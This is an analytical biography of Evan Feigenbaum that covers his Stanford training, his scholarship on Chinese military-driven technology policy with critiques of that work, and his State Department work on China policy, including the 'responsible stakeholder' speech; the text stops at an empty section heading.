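# Evan A. Feigenbaum: his career from Stanford research on Chinese technology to the Carnegie Endowment

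## Who is Evan Feigenbaum, and how was he trained?

Evan A. Feigenbaum is an American political scientist who specialises in China and Asia more broadly. He is vice president for studies at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank based in Washington. He worked at the US State Department from 2001 to 2009, under President George W. Bush, and then at several research institutes and advisory firms. He began his career as an academic, and wrote his doctorate at Stanford University on the Chinese military and its role in the country's technology policy.

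A think tank is a research organisation that studies public policy and tries to influence it, usually by publishing reports and bringing experts and officials together. It is not part of government, though many of its staff have worked in government or hope to. Carnegie specialises in international affairs. Its scholars write about trade, security and economic development, and Baer (2026) noted in *Mission over Model* that several now study how artificial intelligence is affecting those fields.

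Public records suggest that Feigenbaum still held his post in 2026. His biography on the Carnegie Endowment's website, *Evan A. Feigenbaum*, lists him as vice president for studies, overseeing work on East and South Asia at the offices in Washington, New Delhi and Singapore. The page's copyright line reads 2026, but this is weak evidence because many websites update that line automatically. On 19 August 2026, Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre, also listed him with Vijay Gokhale and Anit Mukherjee for a discussion of Asian geopolitics, *Paradigm Shift?* (2026).

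The table below lists his main posts. The dates up to 2009 come from Carnegie's biography. The Miller Center, a research centre at the University of Virginia, gives the same dates in *Evan A. Feigenbaum*, but this is weak confirmation because the two texts match almost word for word and probably share a source. Neither gives years for most of the later jobs, so some of those entries have only a rough date.

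| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1993–94 | Consultant on China, RAND Corporation |
| 1994–95 | Lecturer of national security affairs, US Naval Postgraduate School |
| 1997–2001 | Harvard University: postdoctoral fellow, director of Asian security programmes, lecturer on government |
| 2001–06 | Member of the Policy Planning Staff, State Department, responsible for East Asia and the Pacific |
| from 2005 | Adviser on China to Deputy Secretary of State Robert Zoellick |
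| 2006–07 | Deputy assistant secretary of state for Central Asia |
| 2007–09 | Deputy assistant secretary of state for South Asia |
| from 2009 | Senior fellow for East, Central and South Asia, Council on Foreign Relations |
| from 2010 | Head of the Asia practice, Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy |
| 2010s | Vice chairman, Paulson Institute, University of Chicago |
| from 2012 | Nonresident senior associate, Carnegie Endowment |
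| 2019–20 | James R. Schlesinger Distinguished Professor, Miller Center |
| since 2019 | Vice president for studies, Carnegie Endowment |
| by 2024 | Senior adviser, Macro Advisory Partners, a London advisory firm |

A deputy assistant secretary of state is a senior official who handles a group of countries or issues within one of the State Department's bureaus, under an assistant secretary.

### Beijing, Michigan and Stanford

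Most of what is known about Feigenbaum's teachers comes from Feigenbaum himself. In November 2020 he gave an oral history interview about the Bush presidency, which the Miller Center published as *Interview #1 with Evan A. Feigenbaum* (2021). He was speaking nearly twenty years after he was hired and thirty-five after his first trip to Beijing, to an institution where he had recently held a professorship. He recounts his mentors' remarks from memory, but he is fairly open about the gaps and often says that he may have the speaker or the date wrong.

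By that account, his interest in China began in an eighth-grade social studies class in New York. The class voted on which culture to study, and China won, though he thinks he voted for Africa. He came to share the teacher's passion for China. Few schools in the city offered Chinese at the time, so he took it at a night school in midtown Manhattan.

He dates his serious language study to the summers of 1985 and 1986 in Beijing, while he was still in high school. He went with a Wellesley College programme, one of very few that taught Chinese inside the People's Republic. Mao Zedong had died in 1976, and Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms were only about seven years old. At weekends and in class breaks he travelled by train as far as Qinghai and Gansu in the north-west and Inner Mongolia in the north, often in the cheapest "hard seat" carriages, where he could talk to ordinary passengers. He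 also studied Japanese, at night in New York and then in Tokyo in the summer after he left school. He said he tried to teach himself Thai, Nepali and Tibetan too, without success. Carnegie's biography lists his languages as Chinese, English and French, so he seems not to have kept up his Japanese, at least not to a level he would list.

Feigenbaum chose the University of Michigan largely for its China scholars. The most important of them for him was Michel Oksenberg, a political scientist who had worked on normalising US relations with China as a member of President Jimmy Carter's National Security Council staff. Oksenberg was the first scholar to mentor Feigenbaum, and several of his later mentors had also made policy. As Feigenbaum tells it, Oksenberg put him in a doctoral seminar in his first term as an undergraduate, saying he wanted to see what Feigenbaum could do. Feigenbaum took his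 bachelor's degree in history, but he credits the seminar with turning his fascination with China into an academic ambition.

He went on to Stanford for a master's degree and a doctorate in political science. Oksenberg moved there about halfway through and joined his doctoral committee, but John Wilson Lewis set the direction of his work. Lewis belonged to the first generation of American political scientists to specialise in Communist China, and Feigenbaum says he was Lewis's last student in a career of nearly fifty years.

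Feigenbaum first planned to write his dissertation about farming. He had become interested in rural politics because Deng's reforms, and the use of market incentives, had begun in the countryside. He remembers Lewis replying, "Agriculture? You're from New York City!" Lewis told him to look at defence policy and the military instead. This was Lewis's own field, and he had written, with Xue Litai, the standard histories of China's nuclear weapons and of its nuclear submarines.

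Feigenbaum took from Lewis an interest that went beyond weapons to the military's effects on the rest of China, including its science and industry, the way managers ran large projects, and the networks that tied officers, engineers and politicians together. His early writing built on these questions. He also thinks the change of subject made a government career possible, since a student of the Chinese military has more to offer a foreign ministry than a student of Chinese farming. The table gives this some support. By 1993 he was consulting on China for RAND, which does much of its research for the US armed forces, and by 1994 he was teaching at the Naval Postgraduate School, which educates military officers. He started both jobs before finishing his doctorate.

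He completed his dissertation, *The Military Transforms China*, in 1997. He cites it in a footnote to his 1999 article *Soldiers, Weapons and Chinese Development Strategy*. The article's notes are a useful check on the oral history because they show how he used his training. More than a dozen cite Lewis, usually the books with Xue. Many others cite sources that require good Chinese, including the memoirs of Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who led much of the weapons effort, official histories of the defence industries, and a restricted-circulation edition of Mao's manuscripts. Students of the weapons programmes had to rely on sources like these because, according to one note, the Communist Party's central archive was closed to foreigners.

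Feigenbaum later turned the dissertation into a book, *China's Techno-Warriors* (2003), which argues that military ideas about technology outlasted the threats that produced them. A reviewer in the *China Business Review* remarked on how well it read for a book adapted from a thesis.

Condoleezza Rice was the other important figure at Stanford, though she played a limited part in his training. Feigenbaum was her teaching assistant for a course on the role of the military in politics, and she was one of the five members of his doctoral committee. He does not say that she shaped the dissertation's argument, but her course matched the subject Lewis had steered him towards. By 1997 he had worked closely with someone who would become national security adviser in January 2001.

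### Harvard, 1997–2001

After Stanford, he held two postdoctoral fellowships at Harvard. The first was the Olin Fellowship at the Center for International Affairs, in a programme run by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. The second was at the Kennedy School of Government, Harvard's school of public policy. Carnegie's biography omits the fellowships, but WWSG's *Evan Feigenbaum* (2024), which his speakers' bureau circulates, also mentions two.

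Feigenbaum stayed at the Kennedy School and became an administrator of research programmes, rather than taking a permanent job in a university department, the usual next step for a young political scientist. He was executive director of the Asia-Pacific Security Initiative and chaired the Chinese Security Studies Program. By his own account, he first ran programmes on China and Asia for Robert Blackwill, a former official on the National Security Council staff, and then worked under Graham Allison, who headed the school's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. Allison, Blackwill and the school's dean, Joseph Nye, agreed to back him as director of a new, broader programme on Asian security, presumably the Initiative.

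He kept up some scholarship and teaching alongside this. In July 1999 *International Security* published his article *Who's Behind China's High-Technology 'Revolution'?*, about how bomb makers changed Beijing's priorities. When Roderick MacFarquhar, a well-known scholar of Chinese politics, went on leave, he asked Feigenbaum to take over some of his teaching. Feigenbaum then taught a course on Chinese foreign policy as a lecturer in the government department.

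But the Harvard years mattered to his career mostly because of Blackwill. Feigenbaum describes his role as close to a chief of staff's, and he says Blackwill taught him practical skills that academic training had left out, mainly briefing. When Feigenbaum began to explain something, Blackwill would tell him to imagine that he was General Andrew Goodpaster, President Eisenhower's staff secretary, and that Blackwill was Eisenhower. Feigenbaum then had one minute to get the explanation right.

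The exercise goes against most of what doctoral students learn to do. In a dissertation they are expected to qualify their claims and account for all the evidence, and their examiners have to read the whole thing. A president or a secretary of state may have only a minute between meetings, so an adviser has to decide beforehand which fact matters to the decision. Feigenbaum says he also learned from Blackwill to write better, to organise things, and to negotiate and bargain with people until something got done. His account is flattering to his mentor and there is no other here to compare it with, but it does explain how someone with a thesis on weapons scientists could be useful in a government office on his first day.

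Through the programmes he also got to know visitors to Harvard, among them Stephen Hadley and Dov Zakheim, who both advised Bush during the 2000 campaign. They belonged with Rice and Blackwill to a small group of foreign policy advisers who called themselves the Vulcans. Feigenbaum had no formal role in the campaign and says he was not very political. He called himself an "old-fashioned, hard-nosed, balance-of-power kind of guy" and said the people he admired were Republican realists, who think about foreign policy chiefly in terms of power and national interest. His model was Brent Scowcroft, the first President Bush's national security adviser, for whom both Rice and Blackwill had worked.

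### The job offer from Richard Haass

After the Supreme Court settled the 2000 election in Bush's favour, two of Feigenbaum's mentors joined the new administration, Rice as national security adviser and Blackwill as ambassador to India. Blackwill asked Feigenbaum whether he wanted to go to Washington too, and he said yes.

Around April 2001, Richard Haass, the new director of policy planning at the State Department, called Feigenbaum. He wanted someone to cover China, Japan and Korea, especially China. The Policy Planning Staff does strategic planning for the secretary of state and writes the secretary's speeches. Other parts of the department deal with a country or a problem from day to day, while the planners are supposed to think further ahead and suggest changes in policy. Feigenbaum put the staff's size at no more than 12 to 15 people, so one member may have to cover a whole region.

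The two men already knew each other, partly because Haass had once interviewed Feigenbaum for a job at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, and turned him down. This time Feigenbaum went to Washington to talk, and a couple of weeks later Haass offered him the post.

Feigenbaum thinks Haass called him about the job because Blackwill had been in touch, though he does not claim to have seen or heard the recommendation. He doubts that Rice raised the idea of Washington with him, but gives her some of the credit for his ending up there. Luck and personal ties, which his account emphasises, clearly counted, but so did his qualifications. Haass needed a China specialist, and Feigenbaum had a Stanford doctorate on the Chinese military and was running a programme on Chinese security at Harvard. He would have been a plausible candidate even without a recommendation.

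The timing also helped, because that April an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter, putting China at the centre of US foreign policy. Secretary of State Colin Powell favoured a diplomatic response, while Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Vice President Dick Cheney took a harder line. Feigenbaum recalls that someone close to Powell, perhaps the aide Larry Wilkerson, told him he was there to "help punch out Rumsfeld's guys on China".

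He expected to join an argument about China as a China specialist. He later told the podcast Pacific Polarity, in *Evan Feigenbaum*, that he had been "a very conventional China guy" early in his career and that government service drew him into the rest of Asia. The change began almost at once. He started work at the end of September or in early October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, and by then Haass was also coordinating US policy on Afghanistan. Haass was so short of people that he put the whole planning staff to work on it, including the Latin America specialist and Feigenbaum, who had just come from Harvard.

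## What did he argue about Chinese technology, and does it hold up?

Feigenbaum's main scholarly claim is that the people who built China's nuclear weapons also shaped how the country manages civilian technology. He made it in two articles in 1999 and at full length in *China's Techno-Warriors*. One article, *Soldiers, Weapons and Chinese Development Strategy*, deals with the Mao years. In the other, for *International Security*, he traced Beijing's thinking back to the bomb makers, at a time when many observers saw the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 and reports of Chinese spying on American nuclear and satellite technology as a turning point in that thinking.

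Feigenbaum uses the term "weaponeers" for the scientists, engineers and officers who ran China's nuclear, missile and submarine programmes. Their outlook was technonationalism, the view that technology is fundamental to national security and economic strength, and that economic policy must therefore serve strategic ends. Technonationalists want technology to spread, but they also want to "hold it closely", as Feigenbaum put it in *In Asia, Disruptive Technonationalism Returns* (2019). He did not coin the term "technonationalism", and his 1999 notes cite a 1995 book with "techno-nationalism" in its title, as well as Richard Samuels's study of technology and national security in Japan.

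### From the bomb to the 863 Programme

Feigenbaum's account starts with American nuclear threats. The 1999 article on the Mao years cites a count of seven explicit warnings to China between 1953 and 1958. Mao dismissed atomic weapons in public as "paper tigers", but in October 1954 he told military leaders that such weapons had changed strategy, tactics and weaponry, and that China did not have "the faintest understanding" of the subject. When the Soviet Union later cut off its help, Mao and his colleagues concluded that China had to develop advanced weapons alone.

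China was very poor, and the weapons competed with everything else for money and engineers. Even within the defence establishment, some wanted conventional arms and the basic technologies behind them, while others wanted missiles and nuclear warheads. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the nuclear and missile programmes, argued that they would also help civilian industry because they required new materials, precision instruments and heavy equipment. He compared these products to the rice, oil and salt in a family's kitchen.

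The argument reached its peak in 1961, during a catastrophic famine. According to Feigenbaum's *The Deep Roots and Long Branches of Chinese Technonationalism* (2017), a secret report on Japan's technical progress circulated among the leadership that spring and summer, and Mao decided in favor of closing the gap. This is Feigenbaum's best example of benchmarking, measuring China's technology against a foreign competitor's and setting priorities accordingly.

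The weaponeers also found ways to get things done in a bureaucracy where ministries rarely cooperated. Nie's National Defence Science and Technology Commission oversaw projects that drew on many organisations. When a problem was serious enough, the designers could take it to the country's top leaders. In June 1971, for example, Premier Zhou Enlai held a seminar with the chief designers of China's submarine reactor. Programme leaders gave scientists considerable freedom, despite Maoist hostility to elites, and sometimes had teams compete on rival designs.

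Feigenbaum gave an economic reason why the state had to lead. Managers in a planned economy were rewarded for raising output, which their superiors could easily observe, so they had little reason to spend money on research that might take ten years to produce results. Only officials at the very top could wait that long. The argument resembles the usual case for public research funding in market economies, where firms need quick returns, but he derived it from the incentives of central planning. It is therefore strongest for Mao's China and weaker for a China in which firms compete and keep their profits.

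After 1978 Deng Xiaoping moved resources from nuclear programmes towards conventional weapons and civilian technology. The nuclear weapons scientists lost their priority but kept their methods and their access to the leadership. On 3 March 1986, according to RealClearWorld's *China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (2009), four senior weapons scientists wrote privately to Deng, warning that China would fall behind in a worldwide technological revolution. They proposed an elite research effort in fields from biotechnology to space, and Deng ordered immediate action.

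The result was the 863 Programme, a national high-technology research programme named after the year and month of the letter. It initially covered seven fields. Civilian scientists and officials led five of the planning groups, and the weapons agency led the other two. Feigenbaum takes this as a sign that the strategic approach had spread from the weapons programmes to the whole of Chinese science and industry. He also traces the programme's flexible organisation and its peer review of proposals to the weaponeers.

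The book's central paradox is that China's military approach to technology outlasted the conditions that produced it. The approach took shape between 1950 and 1969, when China faced its greatest external threats, but survived into a period that was, according to the summary published by Stanford University Press, perhaps the country's most benign since the 1840s. In 1987 Qian Xuesen, the father of the missile programme, was still telling colleagues to prepare for a century of "intellectual warfare". Deng defended an expensive particle collider by pointing out that the bomb and the satellites had made China an influential power. Feigenbaum argues that the approach had become part of how leaders thought and how their institutions worked, so it no longer needed a military threat to sustain it.

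He did not think this was good for China. In the last chapter he recommended that the country "break with the past" and rely more on entrepreneurs and the global economy, because "the threats of yesterday have slipped into history".

The paradox may be less puzzling than Feigenbaum made it. Zuoyue Wang's *The Chinese developmental state during the Cold War* (2015) shows that Mao expected about ten years of peace when the bomb project began in 1955–56. Mao wanted the bomb partly for prestige and partly so that other countries could not bully China. Feigenbaum quotes Mao making similar arguments in 1954 in his notes. If national standing was one of the original motives, there is less reason to expect the policy to end when the danger did.

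### Reception and objections

Reviewers praised the book. Its publisher quotes *Foreign Affairs* as calling it "a masterful review" of the military's dominance of Chinese science and technology, and says the magazine chose it as one of the ten best books on Asia in 2003. Publishers select favorable quotes, but Wang, reviewing the book for the *Journal of Interdisciplinary History*, also called it a major contribution, with more evidence and nuance than earlier work on the subject.

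Wang regretted that the book cites its interviews anonymously and uses few archives, though he accepted that most were closed. Feigenbaum therefore relied heavily on memoirs and official histories.

Mao clearly saw some version of the Japanese report, because his written comments on it, dated 16 July 1961, survive in a restricted edition of his manuscripts. But a note in *Soldiers, Weapons and Chinese Development Strategy* concedes that what he saw may have been a summary by Nie's staff. If so, Nie, who wanted the money, decided what Mao read. Nie's memoirs are also one of the main sources for the episode. The 2017 essay repeats the story without mentioning that Mao may have seen only a summary.

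Feigenbaum tried to check the memoirs, citing a speech from April 1963 to show that Nie had made his case for the programmes at the time. He could not do much more because archives were closed, and Wang was still complaining about this in 2015. But people who write memoirs tend to exaggerate their own importance, and Feigenbaum's thesis is about how important these people were. The programmes certainly existed, but it is harder to establish how much credit Nie and his colleagues deserve for later policy.

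The 12-year science plan of 1956 raises a different doubt, about whether the weaponeers' methods were their own. The plan covered everything from mining to medicine and aimed to bring important fields close to world standards by 1967. Wang's history describes how officials and scientists drew it up. A Soviet adviser proposed national planning of research in January 1955. The next year, about 600 specialists lived in a Beijing hotel for four or five months to turn suggestions from some 1,000 scientists into a single plan, which about 700 Soviet specialists later reviewed. The weaponeers cannot take sole credit for bringing together experts from rival institutions and comparing the country with foreign leaders, because Chinese officials were already doing both five years before the Japanese report.

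But the military also had a large part in the plan, so the plan complicates Feigenbaum's account without refuting it. Wang suspects that the decision to build nuclear weapons shaped the plan more than the Soviet proposal did. The plan's emergency measures covered the bomb, missiles and four fields that supported them, including semiconductors and computers. Qian, who had advised the US Air Force before returning to China in 1955, headed the group that drafted the final version, and Nie took over the planning commission in late 1956.

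A bigger difficulty is that the book follows Chinese views of technology only from 1950, though some of their roots are older. Chinese scientists had picked up the idea of planned science from Soviet and British debates in the 1930s, under the Nationalist government. The war with Japan then persuaded many of them that research should serve the state's practical needs, and the Communists inherited these scientists and their institutes. The wish to catch up with the West goes back further, to Chinese reformers of the nineteenth century, according to an essay in *American Affairs*. In 2017 Feigenbaum still dated the pattern to "at least the Korean War", allowing for earlier origins without exploring them.

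Feigenbaum knew that weapons work could come at the expense of civilian industry, and in his notes he discusses what civilians stood to lose if the army won the budget argument. He also lists fields that gained from weapons work, such as metallurgy and chemicals. But those gains do not show that the country benefited overall, since the same engineers might have achieved more in civilian factories. The 1986 letter is a problem for his argument, because its four signatories, all veterans of the weapons programmes, told Deng that decades of militarisation had crippled civilian science.

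The 863 Programme may also have had origins outside the weapons programmes. The scientists who proposed it cited President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative and Europe's Eureka research programme. Civilians led five planning groups, which fits Feigenbaum's account of military methods spreading, but fits equally well with civilians having their own ideas. The programme's use of peer review does not settle the matter either, because civilian science agencies in many countries use it. The weapons scientists clearly got the programme started, but it is much less clear that they supplied its methods.

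### Markets, foreign firms and the return of industrial policy

Feigenbaum first showed how much state programmes had achieved, then argued in the last chapter that state direction was holding China back. These positions are compatible if the programmes mattered a great deal for weapons and scientific capacity but much less for economic growth. The economist Barry Naughton (2021), in *The Rise of China's Industrial Policy, 1978-2020*, supports the point about growth. He defines industrial policy fairly narrowly, as government intervention to favour particular sectors, and attributes none of China's economic success up to 2005 to such policy.

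His history also explains why the last chapter would have seemed sensible in 2003, when an observer could reasonably conclude that markets and foreign firms were the future. Under Zhu Rongji, premier from 1998 to 2003, the government almost stopped intervening in this way. Zhu approved no new nuclear power plants, declined to restart work on a large airliner and did not follow up a troubled state investment in chipmaking. Meanwhile foreign companies poured in. By the middle of the decade China was the world's largest exporter of high-tech products, and firms with foreign investment made 88% of those exports.

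The policy changed in 2006, when the government adopted a 15-year science and technology programme with 16 "Megaprojects", which brought back all three areas Zhu had dropped. Spending on the projects rose from 6 billion yuan in 2008 to 33 billion in 2009, during the financial crisis, then levelled off at around 45 to 50 billion a year. In 2010 the government added a programme for "strategic emerging industries", and it issued 439 policies to carry this out between January 2011 and June 2014. The trend continued in 2024, when the government's work report put industrial modernisation and science ahead of expanding domestic demand, the top goal the year before, according to *Xi Jinping's Plan to Save China Through Science* (The Scholar's Stage).

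The last chapter holds up well as a description of what was driving growth in 2003. It was a poor guide to what Beijing would do next, though Feigenbaum was giving advice more than making a forecast. The rest of the book turned out to be a better guide. A senior official headed a typical Megaproject and a chief engineer or designer ran its research, much as in the old weapons programmes. Seven of the 16 Megaprojects were military or dual-use (both civilian and military). Premier Wen Jiabao justified the push into emerging industries as Nie might have, by saying that China had missed four technological revolutions since the 1700s.

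By 2017 Feigenbaum was emphasizing the continuity of China's approach to technology. He told readers alarmed by "Made in China 2025", Beijing's plan to move into more advanced manufacturing, that none of this was particularly new, and that strategic approaches to technology had persisted for seven decades under five leaders. He still held some of the doubts that had been the conclusion of his book, warning that industrial policy can be "awfully self-limiting" and that top-down innovation suffers from bad incentives and poor judgement of risk, but he now presented them as caveats.

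Naughton's chronology has a gap of about eight years in the middle, which is a problem for that story. Feigenbaum recounts in his essay that in 1999, during this gap, Zhu heard complaints that American seed research was making China's own work uncompetitive, and authorised 500 million yuan on the spot for research on transgenic plants. This suggests that Zhu shared the technonationalist instinct. But the Megaproject for genetically modified plants later received 20 billion yuan, 40 times as much. Naughton says that China never adopted a laissez-faire philosophy towards technology. Technonationalist beliefs seem to have survived the Zhu years, even though most of the spending and the bureaucracy behind it disappeared.

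The beliefs alone also cannot explain why the spending came back. Naughton attributes much of its return to the economic ministries, which gained control of the new policies, and to the financial crisis, which convinced officials that decisive intervention worked. These officials were not weaponeers and had their own reasons to support the spending.

Feigenbaum's 2019 essay fits this history better. In it, he described technonationalism as having receded and now returning. He explained that military research had once produced "spinoffs" for the civilian economy, but that from the 1960s commercial electronics increasingly drove weapons development, a reversal he called "spin on". Production and research also spread across borders, and until recently most governments had been content to let commerce lead. He also stopped treating technonationalism as mainly Chinese. He found it in India, South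 Korea and the United States, where he thought officials were copying parts of the state-led approach they criticised in Beijing. And he no longer wrote as if the threats were past, since competition between Washington and Beijing was growing despite their economic ties.

### Recent views on Chinese technology and AI

In his interview with Pacific Polarity, from around June 2025, Feigenbaum was more interested in factories and firms than in state plans. He called Shenzhen "a wonderland of hardware", where companies can design, build and improve a product faster than anywhere else. He also admired how Chinese firms combine hardware with software, and gave the drone maker DJI as an example.

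He judged Chinese innovation industry by industry, and thought China had been much more successful in electric vehicles than in semiconductors. Chinese industrial policy targeted both after 2006, so government backing cannot fully explain either result. In biotechnology, he said, Chinese firms had begun by doing contract work for others and were now developing their own drugs. He joked that if Chinese scientists cured cancer, half of Washington would call it awful, and he worried that Americans would cut themselves off from Chinese treatments for security reasons.

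He has discussed AI mainly as a dual-use technology. In 2019 he wrote that the same hardware and software could transform industry, jobs and defence at once, and that this had motivated a new generation of technonationalists. In 2025 he made the same point about fast computing, which can advance medicine but also simulate a nuclear weapons test. He considers the security concerns legitimate, but thinks the United States has not worked out which research it needs to restrict and which it would lose by restricting. He takes no position on AI safety in either essay or in the interview.

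He was pessimistic about the two governments reaching a bargain over technology. He said the American impulse is to control it and the Chinese impulse is to "indigenize" it, which leaves very little that China wants and the United States is prepared to give.

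## What did he do at the State Department?

Most of the detail about Feigenbaum's eight years at the State Department comes from his own oral history. Official records confirm his posts and many of his trips and speeches, but they rarely show who had an idea first.

His first job, on the Policy Planning Staff, covered China, Japan and Korea. The U.S. Department of State's *Biography of Evan A. Feigenbaum* (2006) also lists Taiwan, eleven Southeast Asian countries, Mongolia, Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific islands.

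### Afghanistan and a "global" China

Feigenbaum recalled that by the time he started work, the attacks of 11 September had made China a side issue. He could no longer join the argument he had expected to, but Afghanistan gave him another opening. China borders Afghanistan and belonged to the Six Plus Two, a contact group of Afghanistan's six neighbours, the United States and Russia. He could therefore ask what Beijing would contribute to a problem on which the two governments were not already deadlocked, unlike Taiwan and the South China Sea.

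His first chance was the Tokyo donors' conference on rebuilding Afghanistan. The planning staff had to approve the department's cable about the invitations, and Feigenbaum noticed that nobody had thought to include China. He complained to Haass, arguing that China was a neighbour and a member of the contact group, and had backed both of the relevant Security Council resolutions after the attacks. The United States then made sure that China was invited. China had already promised Afghanistan some money directly, and it made a modest pledge at Tokyo and another at a later conference, which he thinks was in The Hague. He cared less about the sums than about China having to coordinate with other donors, since it usually preferred to give aid on its own.

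This is easy to believe, since he claims only to have caught an omission in a cable. He is also frank about the limits of the cooperation. The administration wanted China to do more, but when China made a fairly useful offer of a de-mining unit for Afghanistan, Peter Rodman at the Defense Department asked why anyone would want the Chinese running around there. Feigenbaum thinks the United States turned the offer down.

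Feigenbaum also worked on how Powell spoke about China. Because the planning staff wrote the secretary's speeches, he could go to the chief speechwriter, Lynne Davidson, as well as to Haass and Wilkerson. He told them that whenever Powell said "China" in public, he should also say "global". Powell would sometimes use the word to describe China as a global player and sometimes to press it to accept global responsibilities. Feigenbaum says that Powell did this in almost every statement on China from the period. Readers can check this against the published speeches, though a match would not show whose idea it was. Feigenbaum's official biography confirms that he worked on Powell's speeches about Asia.

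In *China's Evolution as a Global Power*, a summary for Carnegie, Feigenbaum (2020) wrote that the attacks and the administration's Afghanistan policy put pressure on Beijing to take on global responsibilities before people saw it as a global player. By his account, this pressure had little effect before 2005. He says Chinese officials were slow to understand what the Americans wanted because their main worries were at home: keeping the Party in power, keeping the economy growing and creating millions of jobs a year.

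There were some signs of change. In about 2003 Cui Tiankai, then head of policy planning at the Chinese foreign ministry, asked Haass's team about the Millennium Challenge Account, a new American programme that tied aid to good governance. The Americans were astonished that he cared, but Cui explained that Chinese companies in Africa were complaining about corruption.

A conversation about Pakistan best shows what Feigenbaum wanted from China. After the 2001 attack on India's parliament, Washington asked China to press Pakistan, its close partner, to stop militants from crossing into the Indian side of Kashmir. Wang Yi, Haass's counterpart in policy planning and later China's foreign minister, told Haass that China had passed on the American messages. Feigenbaum had hoped China would tell Pakistan that China itself wanted the infiltration to stop.

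### The North Korea memo

In October 2002 James Kelly, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, went to Pyongyang and confronted North Korean officials over a secret uranium enrichment programme. Enriched uranium gave them a second route to a bomb, besides the plutonium covered by a 1994 agreement with the United States. Kelly's team left believing the North Koreans had admitted to the programme. Kelly then consulted Tokyo and Seoul but, as Feigenbaum remembers it, did not go on to Beijing.

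In a memo to Powell, Feigenbaum and Haass asked, "What about China?" They argued that China supplied much of North Korea's coal and power, and that the United States was making too little use of this leverage. Feigenbaum remembers Powell scribbling something nice on the memo and telling Haass that he had sent it to Rice, Rumsfeld and Cheney. Feigenbaum says the memo persuaded all the main figures, including Rumsfeld, who liked the idea of testing China.

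By his account, the effort culminated in President Jiang Zemin's visit to Bush's ranch in Crawford, Texas. Bush told Jiang there that China had to put pressure on its ally North Korea, and that the United States would act without China if it refused. Feigenbaum did not sit in on the president's meetings about China, so his account of this exchange must be secondhand. Jiang seemed to agree, though in front of reporters he kept to the usual phrases about peace, stability and close consultation. China then organised three-way talks with the United States and North Korea, followed by the Six-Party Talks, which added South Korea, Japan and Russia. Feigenbaum did not attend these but stayed in Washington, where he worked on strategy and on Kelly's presentations.

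China was willing to host talks and press North Korea, within limits. When its coal shipments to North Korea fell for a couple of months, officials in Washington took this as a deliberate move to bring Pyongyang to the table. Chinese diplomats also complained freely to Kelly about how difficult the North Koreans were. But by early 2004 it was clear that Beijing would not cut off fuel long enough to threaten the regime's survival. Some people in the administration had hoped it would, but Feigenbaum says he never assumed this in his memo.

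It is hard to say how much the memo mattered. It may have given Powell a useful paper to circulate, but the policy would probably have gone in this direction without it. Kelly liked the idea, Michael Green and James Moriarty of the National Security Council staff were already pushing the same way, and the idea was fairly obvious given how much North Korea depended on China. The planners also did not always get their way. Feigenbaum recalls that they wrote the first draft of Bush's first National Security Strategy, and that Rice threw it out and had Philip Zelikow write a new one.

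### Zoellick and the "responsible stakeholder"

Feigenbaum's influence grew in 2005, after Rice became secretary of state and chose Zoellick as her deputy. A few months later, the planning staff briefed Zoellick on three subjects, including Iran and Africa. Zoellick interrupted to ask who worked on China, and Feigenbaum raised his hand.

Feigenbaum gave Zoellick an argument that he had already tried on Powell without much success. He argued that China already belonged to the international system that American officials still talked about "integrating" it into. It had a permanent seat on the Security Council, had joined the World Trade Organization and had signed agreements on subjects from the ozone layer to chemical weapons. The United States should now care about how China behaved as a member, and whether it would help to sustain a system from which it had gained so much. Zoellick asked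 for a paper, and Feigenbaum was soon working largely for him, though he stayed on the planning staff. Much of the work was arguing by email about China's power and what Washington should want from it.

Zoellick made the argument public in September 2005, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. By Feigenbaum's account, he wrote the building blocks of the speech, and Zoellick's chief of staff, Chris Padilla, turned them into a draft. One of Feigenbaum's lines urged China "to rise to the responsibilities of a stakeholder". Zoellick and Padilla shortened this to "responsible stakeholder", which the administration then used to describe a China that helps uphold the international system it benefits from. Padilla worried that the phrase sounded like business-school jargon, and the group tried "responsible power", "responsible player" and several others. Feigenbaum argued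 for "stakeholder" because it implies that a country has something to gain or lose.

So Feigenbaum claims the longer wording and credits others with the short phrase. He credits Zoellick with the larger idea, which he says Zoellick had been writing and speaking about for years. He says his own memos to Powell used the phrase "constructive stakeholder", but he thought getting them would take a freedom of information request. His official biography supports the general picture, calling him a strategic adviser on China to Zoellick, but does not cover who wrote what.

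He then helped to explain the idea to Beijing. He wrote Zoellick a paper of twelve or thirteen pages answering the nastiest questions he could imagine a Chinese official asking, such as who gets to judge whether a country is being responsible, and what right the United States had to ask, after invading Iraq. He and Stephen Krasner, by then the director of policy planning, explained the idea to the Chinese ambassador over lunch. The ambassador wanted to know why Zoellick had said "stakeholder" and not "shareholder", since countries hold shares in the World Bank.

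The main forum for this was a new series of meetings between Zoellick and Dai Bingguo, the executive vice foreign minister. The Chinese called it a strategic dialogue, but the Americans called it the senior dialogue because they reserved the word "strategic" for allies. At the December 2005 session, Dai put aside his official papers and spoke from handwritten notes, listing the ways China was already a responsible stakeholder, including its part in UN peacekeeping and its contributions to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Zoellick afterwards took him through a snowstorm to Franklin Roosevelt's house at Hyde Park, to make a point about great powers building a postwar order together.

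Feigenbaum takes Dai's list as proof that the Chinese understood the concept. They clearly did, but Dai also seems to have been saying, politely, that China was already doing enough.

By 2020 many Americans considered the speech naive. Feigenbaum replied that they were treating it as a scorecard, when Zoellick had meant it as a concept that would move the debate from China's membership of institutions to its conduct, and from East Asia to the world. He also pointed out that on the night of the speech, many of the guests thought it far too harsh. He remembers the diplomat Richard Holbrooke "turning green". One well-known woman jabbed a finger into Feigenbaum's chest and asked whether he had written that terrible speech.

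Feigenbaum has a good case that the speech anticipated later arguments about China, and the reaction in the room suggests it was tougher than people now remember. But the scorecard defence goes too far, because if the aim was to change how China behaved, it is fair to ask whether China's behaviour changed. He answers that China "stepped up" on some issues and failed to on others. He mentions Darfur and Iraqi debt relief as tests but gives no result for either. He also says that Rumsfeld, and probably Rice, doubted from the start how well the approach would work.

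### Central Asia

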